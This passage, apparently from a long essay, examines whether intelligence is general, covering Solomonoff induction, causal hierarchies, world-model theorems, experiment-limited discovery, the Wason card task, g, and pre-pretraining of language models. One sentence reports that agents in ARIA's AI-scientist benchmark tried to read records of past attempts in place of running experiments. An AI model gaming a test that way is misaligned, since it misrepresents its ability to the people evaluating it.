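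Astronomers could tell the theories apart because they had other data. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and photographs taken during a solar eclipse showed starlight bending near the Sun. Without such data, the odds between the theories stay close to the prior odds. If Newton's program is 100 bits shorter, for example, Solomonoff's prior puts the odds at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in its favour.

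Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be under consideration, and this weaker claim may well be true. Einstein began from the similarity between gravity and the acceleration of a cabin, which the falling apple does suggest. But Solomonoff's learner has every computable theory on its list before it sees any frames, so a theory's presence on the list doesn't show that the learner inferred much from the video. A physicist needs to know which theory to rely on, and the video doesn't contain enough information to determine that.

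titotal ended with a trick. The pictures of an apple and some grass in the article were computer animations, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A reasoner that confidently inferred either theory from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### Same data, opposite causes

Some questions cannot be answered even with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose half the patients at a clinic carry a certain stomach bacterium (*X* = 1), half have an inflamed stomach (*Y* = 1), and 80% have either both or neither.

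| | No inflammation (*Y* = 0) | Inflammation (*Y* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **No bacterium (*X* = 0)** | 40% | 10% |
| **Bacterium (*X* = 1)** | 10% | 40% |

The bacterium may cause the inflammation. In that case, who carries it is random, and *Y* matches *X* 80% of the time. Or the bacterium may move into stomachs that are already inflamed, in which case *Y* is random and *X* matches *Y* 80% of the time. Both explanations predict exactly the percentages in the table, so the records of a million patients would give zero bits of evidence about which is true.

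Now suppose a researcher infects randomly chosen volunteers, which sets *X* to 1. If the bacterium causes inflammation, 80% of them will have it. If inflammation attracts the bacterium, the figure will stay at 50%, because adding bacteria does not affect the cause of the inflammation. If the first explanation is true, each volunteer provides an average of about 0.28 bits in its favour, so about 72 volunteers would provide 20 bits, or odds of a million to one.

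In 1984, when many physicians doubted that bacteria caused stomach disease, the Australian physician Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori* and developed an inflamed stomach. An experiment on one volunteer proves little, but it tested whether the bacterium could cause inflammation, which counting bacteria in patients could not settle.

The computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general theorem about this in 2022. They distinguished three levels of question:

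- *Association*: how common is inflammation among people who carry the bacterium?
- *Intervention*: how common would it be if we gave people the bacterium?
- *Counterfactual*: would this patient, who has both, have stayed healthy without the bacterium?

Their *causal hierarchy theorem* is that, for almost every causal system, a complete set of answers at one level does not determine all the answers at the next. "Almost every" here means that if someone chose the system's probabilities at random, the chance of getting an exception would be zero.

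Experiments have limits too. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have recovered. The trial would give the same result in both cases, however many patients it included.

People often learn about causes from observation, but they add assumptions. If a physician knows that patients caught the bacterium years before any inflammation, the inflammation cannot have attracted it. A common cause, such as poor diet, could still explain both, so the physician also needs a reason to rule that out. These assumptions are premises about stomachs and bacteria, not laws of logic.

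### A lock that gives no hints

Even when experiments are possible, each one may reveal very little. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, so identifying the right one takes only 13.3 bits of information. Fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to find it. But if the lock only opens or stays shut, each try tests a single combination and nearly always fails, so the first try gives about 0.0015 bits on average. Finding the combination takes about 5,000 tries on average, even for an ideal reasoner.

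Better feedback would help here, but more intelligence wouldn't. If the lock showed whether the right number was higher or lower, a person could halve the range each time and would never need more than 14 tries. If each dial clicked at its correct digit, ten tries would always be enough. Knowledge about the owner would also help. Someone who knew the owner had used a day and month would have only 366 possibilities to test.

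Most real problems give more feedback than this lock. A drug that fails to cure a patient may still lower the fever or the number of parasites in the blood, and a good reasoner can use such hints to choose the next drug. How far reasoning can replace trials therefore depends on how much can be learned from a failed trial.

### What a competent agent must contain

An agent that reliably opens a lock on the first try must somehow contain the combination. More generally, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of goals must contain a *world model*, which here means a good estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state.

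Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The chances of what happens after each action never change.
- Some series of actions leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.
- The agent can choose between at least two actions, and does so without randomness.
- The agent accepts a goal made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Its probability of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible, where *δ* is its failure rate.

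The proof extracts the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 80% of pulls, but we don't know that figure. We give the robot this goal: "Either press the red button, then pull the door 100 times and open it at most *k* times, or press the blue button, then pull it 100 times and open it more than *k* times." The robot has to press a button before pulling the door, and its choice reveals which result it is more likely to achieve.

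When *k* is 0, a perfect robot presses blue, because the door will almost certainly open at least once. When *k* is 100, it presses red. If we raise *k* one step at a time, it switches from blue to red at 80, so we can work out the 80% from its choice of button, without watching it pull the door.

An imperfect agent may change buttons too early or too late, but only by a limited amount. If *P* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

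√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

A hundred pulls make 201 sub-goals, one for the button and two for each pull. With *P* = 0.8 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 4 percentage points for a hundred pulls and about 0.4 points for ten thousand.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error in the extracted model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

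The result does not cover agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent may know which action is best for each target without knowing how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that one cannot infer any useful limits on these probabilities from the agent's choices.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state, provided the failure rate is below one half. Oddly, the theorem therefore applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals concern the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. He adds that an agent can pursue these goals by moving almost at random and needs to reason only about its first choice.

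That explanation also exposes a weakness in the argument. The goals in the proof are very close to bets on the probabilities, so it is unsurprising that an agent that always bets well must know the odds. A robot that carried parcels reliably might do badly on goals about opening a door at most 80 times, and then we could infer nothing from the theorem about what the robot knew.

Still, the theorem implies that an agent with broad competence in a hospital, as the theorem defines it, must contain domain-specific knowledge, such as the chance that a particular door there opens. Logic without premises cannot supply this knowledge, so it cannot be the basis for such competence. The theorem does not rule out general learning from data, because it does not concern how the agent got its world model. A designer could have built the model in, or the agent could have learned it by the same method it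 would use anywhere else.

The world model can also leave out some facts about causes. Richens and colleagues note that when *X* and *Y* change together, the model need not specify which causes the other. An agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing this, but it would need to know it if someone altered the environment, for instance by giving every patient an antibiotic that killed the bacterium.

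### Do experiments set the pace?

If an agent must get its world model from the world, the world may limit how fast it can learn. Pinker and Deutsch made this argument in their dialogue with Walker. Pinker said that people cannot deduce knowledge from the position and speed of every particle, and have to explore at a rate the world allows. His example was randomised trials of medical treatments. Deutsch used the same point against the fear of runaway AI, arguing that a machine trying to improve its own hardware would have to do experiments, which take time "no matter how fast it thinks".

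This is plainly right in some cases. A trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, even if Aaronson's sped-up Einstein designs it in a second. But Pinker and Deutsch didn't estimate how many experiments a discovery needs, and there are several ways to run fewer experiments or finish them sooner.

Simulation worked for AlphaGo Zero because the program had the exact rules of Go. A simulation can show what follows from known laws, which makes it a form of deduction. It cannot show whether those laws are true, because a simulated apple falls however its programmer decided. Similarly, a simulated lock opens only with the combination that somebody entered.

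AlphaFold is a mixed case. It can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes, where laboratory work might take months. But it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had measured over several decades. It made a huge number of new experiments unnecessary by making better use of old ones, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people waste data.

Researchers can also run experiments in parallel. A thousand people with copies of the same lock could divide up the combinations and finish within ten tries each. This would take far less time, though no fewer tries in total. A hospital group can likewise shorten a drug trial by enrolling patients in fifty cities at once. It still has to wait for the drug to act, and it cannot plan a second trial around the first one's results until it has them.

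Choosing better experiments reduces the number needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, and a test is sensitive enough to detect it in a mixture. Testing the samples one by one takes about 500 tests on average. A laboratory that tests a mixture of half the samples, then repeats this with whichever half contains the virus, needs at most ten. Physicists have begun to use machines to help design experiments. *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper in Nature, explores how AI could search a vast range of equipment set-ups and propose new layouts.

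Pinker and Deutsch are therefore right that thought cannot replace every experiment, but their argument puts only a loose limit on the speed of discovery. A faster or better reasoner would gain little on a problem like the lock and a great deal on one like the blood samples, and nobody knows how much of medicine resembles each.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton proposed building AI that learns through contact with the world. They argued that systems trained to imitate human writing would run short of good data and struggle to go beyond what people already knew. They wanted agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements, such as a patient's heart rate or an exam result, and not only from a person's opinion of whether an action looked sensible.

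Silver and Sutton's best evidence came from mathematics. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more, with a computer program checking each step. This is an impressive example of learning without a teacher, but checking a proof takes little effort and gives an exact answer, as Leibniz noticed, while testing a treatment takes far more effort and gives a less certain one. Silver and Sutton accepted that a new drug would still need trials in the real world. They thought this might naturally limit how fast AI could improve itself, which is close to Deutsch's view.

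### Models that have read only old books

Silver and Sutton imagined an AI trained on the thought of earlier times. It might explain a physical event by spirits if its texts were 5,000 years old, and by Newton's mechanics if they were 300 years old. They argued that it could get further only by making predictions and testing them. In 2026 researchers began to train models of this kind.

Demis Hassabis proposed a version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"). He suggested training a language model on what people had written by 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model would have far more to work with than a few frames of video. By 1911 astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for half a century, mathematicians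 had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had published his argument about gravity and acceleration. Completing the theory from these materials would be a major achievement, but it would not show that a system could do so without them.

Early results are poor. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He then described experimental results to it, including the *photoelectric effect*, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but Zhang reports that it usually failed and mostly imitated the language of its sources.

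*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931. Later text is hard to keep out of the training data, because archives contain wrong dates and later additions. The team found that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, so if it reproduced a discovery made after 1930, the answer might have been in its training data.

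The failures are hard to interpret too. These models are much smaller than the leading ones and learn from less text, so they may lack general ability, not just the ability to make discoveries. They also cannot do experiments, and a physicist who had read every book printed by 1900 but could not do experiments might not have found quantum theory either.

Today's leading models have the opposite problem, because they have read about relativity many times. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of explanations, some from the history of science and some invented, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right 87% of the time when the real names were included, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when they were disguised.

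Relativity was the exception, at 100% even when disguised, because the model could recognise the formula from its algebra. The result shows that a correct answer about a famous discovery is weak evidence that a model could make such a discovery. It doesn't show that larger models rely only on recall, because the test covered one fairly small model and five pairs.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) avoided this problem in *Nothing from Something* by studying a much simpler discovery. They tested whether small language models, about the size of GPT-2, could work out the concept of zero from arithmetic that did not include it. None could, but the models improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero. Training on ordinary language first roughly halved the number of examples they needed.

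Another way to exclude recall is to test an AI on invented laws. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built five virtual worlds for its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Each world has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. An AI system called Albert proposes hypotheses, picks the most useful one to test, runs the experiment and repeats this for up to 24 hours.

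With GPT-5.5 choosing the experiments, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash it found only two, but it did better in the cause-and-effect world, where it found every relationship. With either model, Albert found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not penalise false rules, so a scientist relying on a single run would do worse than these scores suggest.

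The results are still good evidence that a general system can discover some unfamiliar laws when it can choose its own experiments. In early runs, when records of previous attempts were accessible, some agents tried to read them instead of doing the experiments, and ARIA had to block access to the records.

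## Do people reason by general logic?

People are the standard example of general intelligence, so psychologists have tested whether people apply the same rules of reasoning in every subject. The best-known test is a puzzle that the English psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show D, F, 3 and 7. The participant must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other".

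The right answer is D and 7. Only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule, and either of these could be such a card. The 3 can't break it, whatever is on the back. In general, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so one has to check the P card and the not-Q card. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. *Reason and less* and similar reviews report very low success rates, and *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* gives a typical figure of about 10%.

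*Deductive Reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 1999) concludes that people have a modest competence at deduction, which is useful in daily life. Nearly everyone sees that the D card matters, but people miss the 7. Seeing that it matters takes the same inference as the physician's negative influenza test: if Q would have followed from P, and Q is false, then P is false.

Now suppose the rule is "if someone is drinking beer, that person must be over 18", and the cards show a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. According to *Reason and less*, replacing an arbitrary rule with a social one like this raises accuracy from about 6% to about 80%. The two rules have the same logical form, so something else must explain the difference.

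### Looking for cheats

One early explanation was familiarity, because most people have heard of under-age drinkers. *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) tested this explanation with rules no participant could have met before, such as that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. In one kind of story, cassava root was a prized aphrodisiac, a tattoo showed that a man was married, and unmarried men were not allowed to eat the root. In the other kind, the rule only described what people did, perhaps because tattooed men lived where cassava grew.

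Each of the first two experiments had 24 Harvard students. In the first, 75% chose the right cards when the rule rationed a benefit. In both experiments, no more than 25% did when an unfamiliar rule was only a description.

Cosmides's explanation was that people have evolved a mechanism for detecting cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Trading favours benefits an individual only if it can avoid partners who never return them, so a species that could not spot such partners would not have evolved to trade favours.

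With the cassava rule, the logically correct cards are also the ones that could reveal a cheat. Cosmides separated the two by reversing the rule to "if a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". The logically correct cards are now the tattooed man and the man who is not eating cassava, but a cheat would still be a cassava eater without a tattoo. Most students chose the cassava eater and the man with no tattoo, which is logically wrong but would catch cheats.

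*Leda Cosmides and the Wason Selection Task*, from the University of Pennsylvania, describes a similar effect found by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug. Their rule was that an employee who gets a pension must have worked at the firm for at least ten years. Participants playing the employer tended to look for pensioners who had not worked long enough. Those playing an employee looked for people who had worked ten years and had no pension, though the rule doesn't promise anyone a pension.

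### Explanations without a cheat detector

These results show that people are not simply applying formal logic. Whether they reveal a special mechanism for cheats is much less certain.

Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, proposed that people learn general patterns for kinds of situation, such as getting permission. They gave participants a rule with almost no content: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. With this rule, 61% chose correctly, compared with 19% for a version with letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the permission version also explained the rule a second time and could remind people of many real regulations. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied that Cosmides had applied the idea of exchange too broadly. For example, a person who turns 18 has not given anyone anything in exchange for the right to drink.

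In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a broader explanation based on *relevance*. They argued that people consider whichever consequences of a rule come to mind most easily, and stop when they find one that seems worth checking. "If D, then 3" brings to mind cards with a D and a 3, so people check those. People should do better if a story makes the combination that the rule forbids easy to think of and worth finding.

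In one story, a machine that should print an E behind every 6 has sometimes been printing an A. The manager repairs it and announces that cards with a 6 on the front now have an E on the back. More than half the participants correctly chose the cards showing 6 and A to test this claim, although the story contains no cheats, permissions or benefits.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual "mistake" is a sensible way to gather information. Suppose 10% of the people in a village have eaten a certain mushroom and 20% are ill. Either the mushroom always causes the illness or the two are unrelated, and these two possibilities are equally likely at the start. The table shows how much one could expect to learn by questioning each kind of villager, and how often, on average, people chose the matching card in the experiments Oaksford and Chater reviewed.

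| Card | Villager to question | Expected information | People who choose the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Has eaten the mushroom | 0.61 bits | 89% |
| Q | Is ill | 0.15 bits | 62% |
| Not-Q | Is well | 0.05 bits | 25% |
| Not-P | Has not eaten it | 0.01 bits | 16% |

The order is the same in both columns. Under either theory, most healthy villagers have not eaten the mushroom, so questioning one is rarely informative. Most of the things we make rules about in everyday life are uncommon, so choosing P and Q is a good habit there. But Wason's rule is about four particular cards, and people who treat them as a sample from a larger population are answering a different question. Experiments that varied how common P and Q were have also had mixed results.

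The social and abstract versions may be different problems. *A cheater-detection module?* notes that people usually fail with descriptive rules and succeed with rules about what someone *must* do. The participant has to find out whether a descriptive rule is true. A drinking law stays in force however many people break it, so the participant only has to find the offenders.

Sperber and Girotto concluded in *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* that Cosmides's hypothesis was still untested, because the work on it relied almost entirely on Wason's task. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby answered with a more exact test in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (2010). They varied whether a rule-breaker would gain anything, had acted on purpose, or had much opportunity to cheat. People looked for violations much less when finding one would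 not reveal a cheat. This counts against the view that any rule about permission is enough to make people look for violations. It is weaker evidence against the explanation based on relevance, since an accidental violation may seem less worth finding.

The best evidence for a separate mechanism comes from R.M., a patient whom Valerie Stone and colleagues described in 2002. After brain damage, R.M. solved 70% of problems about safety precautions but only 39% of problems about social exchange, although the two kinds had the same logical form and other people found them about equally hard. However, this is a single patient with extensive injuries.

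### Could a purely general mind cope?

Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby used evolutionary theory to argue for a much broader conclusion, that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not do what human minds do. They gave three main reasons.

- Success means different things in different parts of life. A good choice of food and a good choice of friend have nothing obvious in common, so no single standard tells a learner what counts as a mistake.
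- Only a narrow range of behaviour leads to survival and children, and mistakes can be fatal. A person who had to learn by trial and error which animals were dangerous might not live to use the lesson.
- The number of possible plans grows too fast. With ten options at each of twelve steps, there are a trillion plans, and a mind with no built-in expectations has no reason to start with any of them.

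This is a strong argument against a mind that starts with only the laws of logic, and a good reason to expect a fast learner to have a strong inductive bias. But it doesn't show that the bias must consist of separate mechanisms.

The philosopher Richard Samuels made this objection in 1998. He compared the mind to someone using a library, in which one general reasoner consults many specialised stores of information, some of them innate. Evolution could have supplied one store about cheats, another about dangerous animals and another about food, with the same reasoner using them all. The card experiments can't distinguish this arrangement from a collection of specialised reasoners. R.M.'s injury doesn't settle the question either, because brain damage might destroy one store and leave the general reasoner intact.

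Cosmides and colleagues describe people's specialised tools as working "alongside" some general ones. There is evidence that the general tools matter even for detecting cheats. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave people several kinds of card problem as well as intelligence tests, and those with higher general intelligence did better on problems about social exchange.

### Can people learn to be more logical?

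If people already reason by general rules, teaching them those rules more exactly should help in every subject. Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* traces this belief to Plato, who thought that training in arithmetic made even slow students quicker at everything else.

In 1986, Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver gave card problems to about fifty students in two introductory logic classes, at the start and end of term. In between, the students had about 40 hours of teaching, including the exact rule for "if … then" that the problems require. Their errors fell by only 3 percentage points, a change small enough to be chance. In a separate experiment, neither a short lesson on the rule nor worked examples helped on their own, but the two together did.

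Teaching patterns closer to daily life worked better. A research summary on Grantome reports that lessons on permission and obligation improved reasoning even a week or two later. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) also found that teaching people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are more reliable than small ones, improved their reasoning about many subjects. In one experiment they telephoned students from a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sport. Students called near the end of the course more often gave statistical explanations, such as that a high batting average early in the season may be luck.

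Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found that graduate training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' reasoning about statistics and evidence. Training in psychology, medicine or law also improved reasoning with "if … then" statements, while training in chemistry had no effect on any of these. This is most likely because psychologists and physicians constantly deal with uncertain causes, more than chemists do.

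Logic courses sometimes help people reason about other problems. Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, found significant transfer from undergraduate logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems. So people can learn some abstract rules and use them elsewhere, but only if they recognise when a rule applies, and a semester of formal logic may do little to teach that.

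### What experts know

Studies of chess suggest that expertise depends heavily on knowing particular patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from a real game, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed randomly, the master did no better than the others.

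Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters see a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, so their recall isn't just a matter of better memory. Simon later estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of such groups. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage in recalling random positions, probably because even these contain some familiar groups by chance.

Such skills rarely help with unrelated tasks. In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined the results of many earlier reviews of training in working memory, music, chess and video games. Working-memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks. But its effect on less related abilities, such as reasoning, was small, and it fell to zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

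School is an important exception. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob analysed data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Years of varied study may teach people many useful methods that a few weeks of one exercise do not. Or schooling may improve particular skills that the tests measure without improving any general ability.

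### What infants expect

If people start life with knowledge of particular subjects, it should show up before they have had much chance to learn. Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at events, assuming that infants look longer at what surprises them.

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and back like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped against it. They apparently expected the box to remain there and to be solid. Amanda Woodward found that infants of around six months also have expectations about agents. She repeatedly showed them a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place and grasped the new toy,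 but not when a rod did the same.

Spelke argues that people are born with a few systems of *core knowledge*, for objects, agents, number, geometry and social relations. Studies of five-month-olds are limited evidence for this, because the infants have already had five months to learn and we can't tell from a long look what they were thinking. But newly hatched chicks with no experience of hidden objects search for one behind a screen large enough to conceal it, rather than behind one that is too small. So at least some animals don't have to learn from observation that a screen must be large enough to hide an object.

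Susan Carey's work shows how limited the early systems are. In an experiment she ran with Lisa Feigenson, infants about a year old watched someone drop crackers into two buckets, one cracker at a time. The infants crawled to the bucket with more crackers when the choice was between one and two, or between two and three. They chose at random between one and four, apparently because they could not keep track of more than three objects at once.

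Carey thinks that children build the idea of whole numbers from such limited parts. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" but give a handful of toys when asked for three. They learn what "one" means, then "two" several months later, then "three", and soon afterwards they grasp how the whole list works. In her view, they have combined a memorised list of words with an ability to track small groups to form a concept that neither contained.

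Two readers of Aaronson's blog disagreed about what Spelke's list implies. Nick Nolan took it as evidence that people are specialists who slow down when they go beyond it. Bruce Smith replied that if five simple abilities are enough to produce human thought, a machine with those five and one more could surpass it. The children in Carey's work give Smith's view some support, because they could think about things beyond the five systems.

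### Skills that evolution never tested

People have learned to drive, cure infections, build particle accelerators and prove theorems about prime numbers. None of these could have helped anyone survive 100,000 years ago. A mind made only of separate devices for solving ancestral problems would have no obvious way to do any of them.

In a 2010 paper, Pinker argued that people reuse their mental tools for space, force and social life through metaphor, such as when they speak of prices *rising* or an argument *forcing* a conclusion, and that language lets them combine such ideas without limit. This is plausible, but the ability to apply old concepts to any new subject and combine them freely is itself very general.

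### What *g* measures

Scores on mental tests provide another kind of evidence for generality. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. The pattern holds for almost every mental test since. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* gives the example of an intelligence test with 29 parts, ranging from memory for words to applied problems. Every pair of parts was positively correlated, from 0.046 for the weakest pair to 0.728 for the strongest. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.)

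Spearman's *g*, or general factor, is a single number for each person that summarises this pattern. According to doc.surf's *g factor psychometrics*, it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on any one test.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that *g* need not measure one general mechanism. Suppose people have 1,000 separate small abilities, and how good someone is at one is unrelated to how good they are at the others. Each test uses 500 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 250, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The total of a person's 1,000 abilities will account for half the variation in scores on every test. The scores would look much like real ones, though no general ability went into them.

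This explains how Pinker can defend *g* and still say it is irrelevant to AI. Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, had pointed out that Pinker accepts *g* as valid. She argued, in Aaronson's summary, that since *g* correlates with performance on nearly every intelligence test, and with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, it may measure something that would still make sense well beyond the highest human level.

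Pinker replied that *g* describes differences between people, not how any of them think. He compared it to an overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better suspension and sound systems, but an engineer can't learn how an engine works from the rating. He added that since the 1970s programs had beaten people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits, but this had not helped anyone build a driverless car.

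Pinker is right that a correlation doesn't identify a mechanism, but Constantin's argument doesn't depend on there being a single mechanism. In Thomson's model, someone with more of the 1,000 abilities would do better on every test, and a being with more of them than any human would do better still. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* makes a similar point about strength. Lifting, gripping and fighting use different muscles, but "strength" is a useful word because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others.

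### Minds that are not human

That usefulness depends on whom we compare. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, a reader named Ilay observed that it is fairly easy to say which of two people is stronger, but much harder to say whether a person is stronger than a cow or a jackhammer. All human brains have roughly the same design, which may be one reason people's abilities correlate. A machine with a different design could recall a million digits perfectly and still be unable to plan a meal. Researchers have to measure whether such a machine's abilities correlate, because they can't infer it from human IQ scores.

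The human evidence shows that a mind can be very general without being good at formal logic, because most people fail Wason's four-card puzzle and can still learn medicine. It can't show that every general mind must be like this. A computer program can solve the puzzle perfectly by checking every case. The limits on transfer in people also don't settle how far training in one subject helps an AI system in another.

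AI systems can, however, test some explanations of human reasoning. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that language models also do better on Wason's task when the rule is realistic. Language models did not evolve to detect cheats, so a system can acquire effects of this kind by learning. But the models learned from human writing, and may have picked up habits that evolved in people.

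## Does training on logic improve other abilities?

About forty hours of logic classes barely changed how students did on Wason's card problems. But those students had already spent about twenty years learning other things. Researchers can run a cleaner experiment on a neural network, because they choose everything it learns from. They can train one network on brackets or formal proofs, which have structure but contain no facts about the world, and then on ordinary text, and compare it with a second network trained only on the text.

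A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Training starts with random values for the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, and repeatedly adjusts them. *Pretraining* is the long stage in which a model works through a large body of text, and *pre-pretraining* is a short stage before it that uses abstract data. Researchers often score the result by *perplexity*, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A model that always had to choose among 11 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 11.

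### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tested whether a model that had learned to match brackets would then learn English faster. In a string such as ([{}]), every opening bracket has a partner that closes it. English has similar links between distant words. In "the patient whom the doctors treated recovered", the verb "recovered" belongs to "the patient", with a clause in between. The most useful bracket language in the study also let pairs cross, as in ([{])}.

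A model with a billion parameters was trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on ordinary web pages. It did as well after 1.10 billion tokens in total as a model trained without the brackets did after 1.63 billion, which is 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

Tests on a smaller model suggest that the benefit came from the matching rule. An extra stage of training on random strings made the model worse at English than no extra stage. Extra English helped less than matched brackets did, and so did strings that copied the frequencies of short runs of brackets but ignored the rule. Beyond a certain number of bracket tokens, the model became worse at English again.

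### Different structures teach different skills

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds of abstract data. The researchers trained very small networks on one simple procedure and then on a new task. In one task, the network saw 30 pairs of symbols and had to recall which symbol was paired with a given one. Accuracy was about 10% for networks trained only on this task and 98% for networks first trained on nested brackets. Shuffling the symbols in the most useful data, which destroyed its structure, removed the advantage.

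No single procedure helped with everything. The table shows the effects of training on deleting duplicates from a list and on predicting the next state of a simple cellular automaton.

| First stage | Recalling a partner | Addition | Addition with digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Deleting duplicates | 19% | 53% | 45% | 94% |
| Cellular automaton | 11% | 70% | 91% | 77% |
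| Parts of both networks | 94% | 80% | 83% | 99% |

Training on deleting duplicates helped with sorting but badly damaged reversed addition, while training on the automaton had the opposite effects. For the last row, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid of the two networks. Its *attention* layers, which look up information from earlier in the sequence, came from the network trained to delete duplicates, and its other main layers came from the automaton network. The hybrid beat an untrained network at all four tasks. These results suggest that the networks learned a set of separate skills rather than a single faculty of logic.

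Small amounts of such data also helped larger models. With 2 to 10 million tokens of it, a model could match the usual performance on web text after training on 55% of the usual text. The figure was 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematics.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used more complicated automata. Each sequence came from a grid of 144 cells with ten possible states per cell, and the update rule was a small random network. Every sequence had a new rule, so a model could predict well only by working out the rule from earlier in the sequence. Models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters that trained on 164 million tokens of this data before training on text ended with 4 to 6% lower perplexity than models trained only on text. The automata data also helped more than an extra 1.6 billion tokens of text.

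The gains on reasoning tests were uneven. On school mathematics problems, the share the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts each, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The model showed no significant gain on a programming test.

### Proofs before English

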